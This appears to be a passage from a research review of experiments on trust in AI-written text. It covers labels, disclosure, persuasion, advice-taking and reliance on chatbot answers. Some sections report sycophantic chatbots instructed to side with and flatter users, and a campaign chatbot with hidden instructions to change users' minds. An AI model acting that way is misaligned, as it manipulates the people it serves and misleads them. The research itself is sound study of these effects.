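The researchers conclude that AI authorship reduces trust *only* in mixed settings, but it is safer to say that mixing makes the penalty larger. The variation in ratings between people suggests that the first experiment had a margin of error of two to three points either way, so it could easily have missed a small penalty. Longoni and colleagues did find a penalty when each participant saw only AI-labeled headlines, and it roughly doubled when people saw both labels.

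Participants complained that the supposedly AI-written profiles were cold or inauthentic, but seldom that they were inaccurate. Some resented the host for using AI. One called it lazy and added, "Which makes me question what else they'll be lazy about." This is a judgment about the host's character, and a guest could make it while still believing the profile's entire description of the room.

### Losing trust without losing belief

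*Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) reports that other researchers have found the replicant effect in chats, online dating and email. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) did not find that AI changed how people see text messages.

The most useful follow-up, *Through the Looking-Glass* (Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch, 2026), measured trust and belief separately. In the study, 2,000 people watched six short videos of speakers describing someone they knew. Half of the stories were lies. Some videos were the original recordings, some had retouched faces and virtual backgrounds, and others replaced the speaker with an animated avatar. Participants saw either one type of video throughout or two videos of each type. The table gives average trust on a scale from 0 to 1 and how often participants judged that the speaker was telling the truth.

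| Video | Trust, one type | Trust, mixed | Judged true, one type | Judged true, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.51 | 0.50 | 59.9% | 59.7% |
| Retouched | 0.50 | 0.48 | 58.1% | 57.6% |
| Avatar | 0.49 | 0.42 | 61.5% | 57.7% |

People trusted speakers with avatars a little less when everyone had one, and the drop was about three times as large in the mixed setting, so the replicant effect appeared again. But people were not significantly more likely to think that a speaker with an avatar was lying, and the study was large enough to detect a change of three to five percentage points most of the time. Their accuracy didn't change significantly either. In the mixed setting, they were less sure of their judgments about speakers with avatars, perhaps because they couldn't see the speaker's face.

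Navajas Fernández and colleagues think avatars disturbed people without being a strong enough trigger to end the truth default. Their experiment can't test this, because it asked after every video whether the speaker was lying. It does show that an avatar hardly changes the suspicion threshold of people who are already thinking about lies. (These speakers were also real people talking in their own words, so the result may not apply to text that an AI wrote.)

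### When readers guess the author

According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Do people trust humans more than Chat GPT?*, Joy Buchanan and William Hickman had participants rate the accuracy of statements written by humans and by ChatGPT. Participants who had to guess the author tended to trust statements they believed were human more than those they attributed to ChatGPT, while those who knew the author were equally skeptical of both.

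The experiment also measured whether people acted on their doubts by letting them pay to fact-check statements. People who knew whether a human or ChatGPT had written a statement did this more often. Naming the author seems to have made people warier even when the author was human, perhaps because it drew their attention to who wrote the statement. However, the human and ChatGPT statements were different texts, so one set may have been more accurate, and the label may have canceled out that advantage.

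The first result could arise because doubting a statement makes people suspect that ChatGPT wrote it. The guesses were not randomly assigned, so the result does not show that suspecting ChatGPT makes people believe a statement less. For example, a reader might find the claim that Napoleon banned umbrellas implausible, remember that chatbots make things up, and guess that ChatGPT wrote it. Her guess would then accompany a low rating without having caused it. Clumsy wording could also cause both the low rating and the guess.

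Amazon reviews suggest that readers may suspect AI because they dislike a text. Dibia found that reviewers who suspected AI complained much more about shallow content than other critical reviewers did (a difference of 0.9 standard deviations). Some cited concrete evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist, but others apparently used "AI-generated" as an insult for generic writing. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports a similar pattern for art, where people tend to credit the works they like to humans, whoever made them. It adds that only an experiment that manipulates either liking or believed authorship can show which causes the other.

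The third Airbnb experiment partly solves this problem, because the researchers randomly assigned who believed that the profiles were a mixture. Another experiment could insert a factual error into half the copies of a text and test whether readers of those copies guess "AI" more often. If they do, at least part of the link between suspicion and disbelief exists because disbelief causes suspicion.

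### Admitting AI use and being found out

Readers don't have to guess whether a writer used AI if the writer discloses it. *The transparency dilemma*, by Schilke and Reimann, reports 13 experiments with more than 3,000 people, which consistently found that people who disclose their use of AI are trusted less than people who don't. The experiments covered supervisors, professors, analysts, artists and investment funds. Disclosure reduced trust across different wordings, and whether it was voluntary or compulsory.

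These experiments measured trust in the person or organization, not belief in what they say. If an analyst admits that AI helped with her sales forecast, a colleague may think she cut corners and still find the forecast convincing. He may even find it more convincing if he thinks AI is good at forecasting. Schilke and Reimann found that the drop in trust was smaller, but still present, among people who thought AI was very accurate. They attribute the drop to a loss of legitimacy, meaning that using AI seems less proper or socially acceptable.

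Trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use. This makes sense because someone who is exposed has both used AI and kept quiet about it, which gives others a reason to doubt her honesty. Disclosing the use avoids that doubt but makes some loss of trust certain. If exposure would reduce trust in her one and a half times as much as disclosure would, and she cares only about trust, she does better to stay silent unless the chance of exposure is above two-thirds. If readers are as reluctant to suspect AI as those in the LinkedIn study, many people will decide that silence is worth the risk.

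Long, Oyewole and colleagues, in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, found a similar trade-off for an institution. In December 2024, they showed 1,500 Americans four health messages from the Instagram account of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. As far as the researchers knew, AI had not produced any of them. Some people saw a notice about AI with each message, and others were told only after the last message that AI had generated them all.

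The early notice made the messages less credible, and people retained 17% less of the information. The late revelation came after people had rated the messages, so it couldn't affect those ratings, but it hurt the agency's credibility more and made the agency seem less transparent. People who weren't told about AI didn't suspect it. An agency that mainly wants people to learn the signs of melanoma therefore has a short-term reason not to disclose its use of AI, while one that wants people to trust its next message has a reason to disclose it.

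### What a missing label implies

Labels on some items can also change belief in unlabeled ones. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe 2020 research by Gordon Pennycook and others in which fact-checking labels reduced belief in the headlines that carried them but raised belief in headlines without one. Pennycook's team called this the implied truth effect. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, note that the effect persists even when researchers explain the labeling policy to participants.

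A small implied truth effect can be reasonable. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 headlines are false and fact-checkers flag 50 of those. Among the 950 headlines without a flag, 15.8% are false instead of 20%, so readers should trust them slightly more. But fact-checkers can't check everything people post. If they flag only five false headlines, 19.6% of the rest are false, and readers can learn almost nothing from a missing flag.

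The inference from a missing label to truth is even weaker for AI labels, because a missing label is at best evidence that a human made the content, and humans also make false claims. People seem to draw the inference anyway. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people, in which labeling some AI images made unlabeled content seem more authentic. The labels also lowered belief in posts with true claims. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found a similar effect with images, but Altay and Gilardi found no gain for unlabeled headlines, even when labels were missing or wrong. Perhaps readers are more used to asking whether a picture is real than whether a human wrote a headline.

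### Warnings about what AI can do

A general warning about AI, unlike a label on a particular item, doesn't help readers decide which items to doubt, so it would probably raise suspicion without improving discernment.

Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, ran an experiment with 897 Canadian adults in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video about using ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to produce political disinformation, which used a fake story that Vladimir Putin had been convicted of war crimes as its example. A second group watched a video about making art with the same tools, and a third group saw no video. Everyone then looked at eight news items, each with a headline and an image, and said whether the event had really happened. Four items were genuine, and four were false items that the researchers had made with AI.

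The disinformation video raised the odds of calling an item fake by 16%, equivalent to a rise in probability from 50% to about 54%, for genuine and false news alike. There was no sign that it improved discernment (average d′ was 0.14 after the video and 0.12 without one), although with only eight items per person the study could have missed an improvement of about 0.2. The art video had a slightly smaller effect that could be due to chance. The two videos' effects did not differ significantly, so it is unclear whether the warning mattered or whether seeing what the tools can do was enough.

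The evidence that the video made people more suspicious is also weaker than the significant result suggests. That result comes from an analysis that treated all the answers as independent, although each person gave eight, and this tends to exaggerate certainty. When Tulin and colleagues calculated c for each person, it averaged 0.07 without a video and 0.22 after the disinformation video. (Positive values mean suspicion, as elsewhere in this report, but the paper uses the opposite sign.) The three groups did not differ significantly.

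Tulin and colleagues suggest that people may be starting to presume that online news is false, since even the group without a video leaned slightly toward judging items false. But that group's average response bias (c) was not reliably different from zero. Half of the items were also false, a much higher share than most people encounter in their news.

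## From stated distrust to belief, reliance and checking

Most evidence that people distrust AI comes from ratings of trust or credibility. But someone can give an AI a low rating and still adopt its opinion, follow its advice or pass on its answer without checking. Experiments that measure these outcomes find much less resistance to AI than the ratings suggest, although some were too small to rule out a modest effect.

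### Persuasion under an AI label

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message that took a side on one of four policies, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. An AI wrote every message, and the researchers corrected the factual errors. Some participants were told that the message came from an "expert AI model", some were told that it came from a human policy expert, and the rest saw no author label.

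The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. They moved views 1.04 points less with an AI label than with a human label, and 0.11 points more with an AI label than with no label. Neither difference was statistically significant. Inattention can't explain this, because 92% of the people who saw a label believed the label. Participants judged the messages about equally accurate in all three groups.

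The experiment rules out a large effect better than a small one. The confidence interval allows for the AI label having made a message up to 2.9 points less persuasive than the human label did, which is 30% of the average effect. Among people who believed their label, the gap was 1.82 points and close to significant (p = 0.063). Older people reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one. The experiment would probably also have missed a drop in accuracy ratings as small as the 0.07 standard deviations that Longoni and colleagues found for headlines, because it had about 530 people per group and each rated one message.

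Gallegos and colleagues argue that lawmakers should care most about the comparison between text labeled as AI-written and unlabeled text, because most labeling laws would leave human writing unlabeled. That comparison gives the clearest null result. However, 31% of the people who saw no label already thought an AI had written the message, so a label would have given them no new information.

Other research also suggests that AI labels do little to change opinions. When Wang and colleagues put an AI disclaimer on a news article, people rated the article as less accurate, but their support for basic income did not detectably change. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 people. AI and human communicators had similar effects on attitudes and behavior, but AI was less effective at changing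 what people said they intended to do.

Labels on images are an exception. In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in the post's main claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, and willingness to share the post by 0.15 and 0.11. This makes sense because a photograph of a flood is evidence that the flood happened, while a generated image isn't. By contrast, an argument for paying college athletes doesn't become worse when readers learn that an AI wrote it.

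### Lower ratings, similar influence

The policy experiment can't show whether people follow sources they rate lower, because accuracy ratings didn't differ between labels. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, measured both ratings and influence. They gave 189 British adults six everyday moral dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer online who will pay $300. Participants read four sentences of advice that favored either the selfish or the generous option. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half the participants thought it came from a philosopher.

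Participants rated the reliability of the philosopher's advice at 57.6 out of 100 and the AI's at 51.1. They also found the philosopher more trustworthy, though only when the advice was generous. But the advice's influence on their answers did not differ significantly by whether the advice was attributed to the philosopher or the AI. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read generous advice.

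The finding that the two advisers were about equally persuasive is imprecise. The published statistics imply a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way on the difference between them, which is nearly as large as the effect of the advice itself. One adviser could therefore have been considerably more persuasive than the other without the experiment detecting it.

The second experiment gives better evidence that a poor opinion of an AI doesn't stop people from following it. In it, 490 people answered a dilemma, asked a chatbot called AdviceAI some questions of their own, then answered the dilemma again after reading its advice. Half of them used a version that the researchers had made useless. It told one person with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep at least three varieties of potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the useless version's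 advice at −33 and the good version's at 38.

Both versions then gave the same sensible advice about the dilemma. People's answers changed by 18.5 points on average, with no significant difference between those who had used each version. Apparently people judged the new advice on its own. People's rating of the useless version also rose to about zero after this one sensible reply.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to lower trust with a warning instead. Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. 2,610 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Everyone outside the control group saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation.

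- One banner said only that the chatbot was an AI.
- One added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong.
- One also warned that this harms relationships and well-being.

The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The sycophancy warning lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11, and the longer warning had similar effects. But neither warning significantly changed how right people thought they had been in the conflict or whether they intended to make amends.

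Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the AI without reducing its influence. Their data support this less firmly than the title suggests. The warnings lowered people's sense of being right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, almost as much as they lowered trust in the chatbot's performance. Only one of these effects was statistically significant, but they may well be the same size. The data are compatible with a drop of up to 0.20 standard deviations in people's sense of being right, which exceeds the 0.15 that the researchers had decided in advance would matter. The evidence for their conclusion is stronger on making amends, where the longer warning almost certainly had no effect as large as 0.15.

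Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that disclosure can reduce an AI's influence when they showed people a campaign chatbot's instructions, which revealed a hidden attempt to change their minds. But warnings didn't make people feel less understood by a sycophantic chatbot, which tells them what they want to hear. People may find it harder to discount support for their own side than an argument for someone else's.

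### Relying on ChatGPT, peers and experts

When a task has a right answer, researchers can measure reliance by how far people shift their answers toward advice. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, Fu and Hanaki (2024, revised 2026) paid students in Osaka to judge 30 Japanese news articles written by humans, by GPT-2 (an early language model), or partly by each. For each article, students estimated what percentage was human-written, saw someone else's estimate and could then revise their own.

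In the main experiment, with 87 students, the average weight on advice (the measure Logg and colleagues used) was 0.59 for ChatGPT and 0.33 for other students. The participants had little reason for this preference, since ChatGPT's estimates scored 72.1% for accuracy and the other students' scored 71.9%. Answering "50%" every time would have scored 60.3%.

In 2025, Fu and Hanaki ran more sessions with 133 students and added advice from linguists. The students gave a weight of 0.55 to the linguists' advice, 0.51 to ChatGPT's and 0.32 to advice from students in the earlier sessions. Once again, whether people preferred the machine depended on the human alternative. The linguists' estimates scored only 69.2%, perhaps because the researchers hadn't paid them for accuracy. The students couldn't see this score during the task, so they presumably relied on their assumptions about each kind of source.

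People may therefore rely on an AI more than on an ordinary person, whatever surveys find about trust in AI. Participants in Colombatto and Fleming's experiments also switched to an algorithm's choice more often than to a stranger's. Greater reliance doesn't necessarily change accuracy much. Students' final accuracy was 73.4% with advice from ChatGPT and 72.7% with advice from peers.

### Giving up on "I don't know"

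An AI's answer can also change whether people answer at all. The film questions that Marcoccia and colleagues used, which their AI nearly always got wrong, show how strong this effect can be. In one experiment, the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 44% without the AI to 3% with it. That was the largest drop of the five experiments, but it fell to 8% or lower in all of them. Among people whose pay didn't depend on their answers, the share of correct answers fell from 27% to 9%. (The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* presents these figures together, although they come from different groups of participants.)

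The third study, with 843 people, shows where the extra mistakes came from. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing. The share of wrong answers in the table is 100% minus the other two shares.

| | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| AI, no payment | 11% | 2% | 87% |
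| No AI, payment | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| AI, payment | 16% | 8% | 76% |

Without payment, access to the AI raised the share of wrong answers by 47 percentage points. About 30 of those points came from questions people would otherwise have answered with "I don't know", and about 17 came from questions they would otherwise have answered correctly.

Payment helped a little. Participants with money at stake asked for the AI's advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they got more answers right. But under the payment rule, the average participant with AI access would still have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for someone without it.

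These participants may have been reasonable to follow the AI. They had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions it would get wrong, and several newer models the researchers tried often answered most of the questions correctly. The experiments show what happens when the AI's advice is bad, but not whether people rely on AI too much in general or whether bad advice from a human would have had the same effect.

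In the fourth study, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does above many search results. "I don't know" responses fell from 35% to 1% without payment and from 39% to 7% with payment, so an AI's answer can have this effect even when people don't seek it out.

### Checking the wrong answers

In the study by Yazan and colleagues, the people who checked a chatbot's answers tended to be those who trusted chatbots less, but they checked right and wrong answers alike. Their distrust would have been more useful if it had led them to check the answers most likely to be wrong. Half of the answers were wrong, and every page had a web search button. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 visited none.

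People who trusted the chatbot more also agreed more often with both its correct and incorrect answers. When trust was one standard deviation higher, the odds of agreeing with a correct answer were about 70% higher, and the odds of agreeing with an incorrect one were about twice as high. People who thought a question was hard for the chatbot agreed less often with its answer, whether or not it was correct. In signal detection terms, this looks much more like a difference in threshold (how readily people accept an answer) than in discernment (how well they tell correct answers from incorrect ones). However, the researchers measured trust at the end, so catching the chatbot in a mistake may have lowered trust.

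People who checked a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate, and those who consulted other AI tools were only slightly more accurate. This may be because the researchers chose questions on which sources conflict or mislead. One question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The correct answer was the Champawat tigress, which hunted in Nepal and India, but the chatbot answered the *Anopheles* mosquito, which isn't a single animal. A quick search would probably help more with most factual questions.

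When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed more often with a warm version that used emojis than with a neutral one. But people who used the warm version weren't significantly less accurate, and this was one result among many, so it needs to be replicated. People in this study also knew that the researchers were recording their browsing, and the search button encouraged them to check, so the share who never check is probably higher in everyday use.

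### When people side with the speaker

People resisted an AI much more when it accused someone of lying. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, 373 participants read ten statements about events such as surgery or a car accident, each with a possible motive for lying, such as a bigger insurance payout. Half of the statements contained lies. Participants also saw the verdict of a fictitious lie-detection AI on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), then gave their own on the same scale. The researchers told them that the AI was accurate either 54% or 89% of the time.

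Participants ended up 19.4 points closer to "true" than the AI when its verdict was "lie", but only 5.3 points closer to "lie" when its verdict was "true". They also departed further from its confident verdicts than from its less confident ones, especially when the verdict was "lie".

Truth bias toward the speaker explains the difference better than simple distrust of AI, which should have led people to discount both kinds of verdict about equally. When an AI labels a woman's story about her accident a lie, the reader can't believe both her and the AI, so the more readily he believes her, the less he can believe the AI. If the AI labels her story truthful, he can believe both. A reader with no particular opinion of AI could therefore seem to distrust it when he is only reluctant to think that someone lied.

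The same explanation can account for much of the resistance to confident verdicts. The AI's verdicts were about 25 points from the midpoint on average, so participants ended up at about −6 after an accusation and +20 after a verdict of "true". People who moved halfway from the midpoint toward the AI's verdict and then added 7 points in the speaker's favor would end up almost exactly there on average. They would be 30 points away from an accusation of −45 but only 10 points away from one of −5. The larger gap would look like a rejection of the confident accusation, even though that accusation had moved them further.

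The researchers suggest two other causes. People may worry about the social consequences of a false accusation, and they may overrate their own ability to spot lies. Participants who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies did depart further from its verdicts, but the correlation was modest (0.34).

Whatever the cause, it made them less accurate than if they had copied the AI's verdicts. On a discernment scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the AI, which was 89% accurate, scored 0.90, while the people who saw its verdicts scored 0.76.

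In ordinary life, the same reluctance would often be sensible. Suppose that 7% of statements are lies, as in the diary study by Levine and two colleagues, and that an AI correctly classifies 89% of both truths and lies. Because truths are much more common, about 62% of its accusations would be false. The participants may have brought a habit that works when lies are rare into an experiment where half the statements were lies.

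It would help to repeat the experiment with a human expert making the same accusations. If people rejected those just as often, the fact that the original accusations came from a machine would explain little of why people rejected them.

### Why ratings and behavior differ

Part of the gap between what people say about AI and what they do may arise because distrust has only a small effect on behavior. In Longoni and colleagues' first experiment, the AI label lowered trust in the reporter about ten times as much as belief in the headlines. If that ratio also applied to the sycophancy warnings, which lowered trust by less than 0.2 standard deviations, their effect on users' own judgments would be below 0.02 standard deviations, which none of these experiments could have detected. A difference this small would hardly matter to someone paid to evaluate AI answers on any single answer, though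 it could add up over many thousands.

Ratings may also reflect a general attitude to AI. In the study by Landes and colleagues, people rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, but they rated the advice as equally good under both names. An evaluator who says she is skeptical of AI may therefore judge its answers no more strictly than a colleague who likes it. Her employer would learn little by asking how much she trusts AI. A better method would be to slip some answers already known to be right or wrong into her work, then calculate her suspicion threshold and discernment from her verdicts.

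Another possibility is that arguments persuade partly by their content, so the source hardly matters once people have read them. This would explain why AdviceAI's earlier nonsense didn't make its sensible advice less persuasive, and why labels reduce belief in claims illustrated with images more than they reduce the influence of arguments. Content can't be the whole explanation, though, because in a third experiment by Landes and colleagues, an AI's moral recommendation was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none. Absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. The researchers think people defer to each piece of advice as long as it "seems good enough".

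A habit of accepting whatever seems reasonable would be a serious problem for an evaluator, because a wrong answer from a good chatbot rarely looks absurd. She would catch an absurd claim but miss a wrong date. Reminding her that an AI wrote the answer probably won't help much. She needs to check specific claims, for instance by redoing a calculation or opening the cited source.

Checking takes effort, which probably explains some of the reliance on factual answers. In the study by Marcoccia and colleagues, paying participants for accuracy led them to consult the AI less and get more answers right. Yet a third of the people in the study by Yazan and colleagues never opened an ordinary website, even though the page had a search button. Effort can't explain why people followed moral advice, because they couldn't have looked up the answer to a question such as whether to sell a laptop to an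 uncle.

The cost of checking depends on how an evaluator is paid. Suppose she earns 50 cents per answer and takes one minute to read an answer and four more to check it. She makes $30 an hour if she checks nothing and $6 if she checks everything. An employer who wants careful evaluations should pay for her time or reward her for finding errors.

She also shouldn't rely on a feeling of doubt to decide which answers to check, since participants' decisions to check were unrelated to whether the chatbot was right. She could instead check a random sample, plus every answer where a mistake would do serious harm. On questions she might be able to answer herself, it may also help to write down her own answer, or "I don't know", before she sees the AI's. None of these studies tested this with evaluators, but it would at least record what she knew before the AI's answer could influence her.
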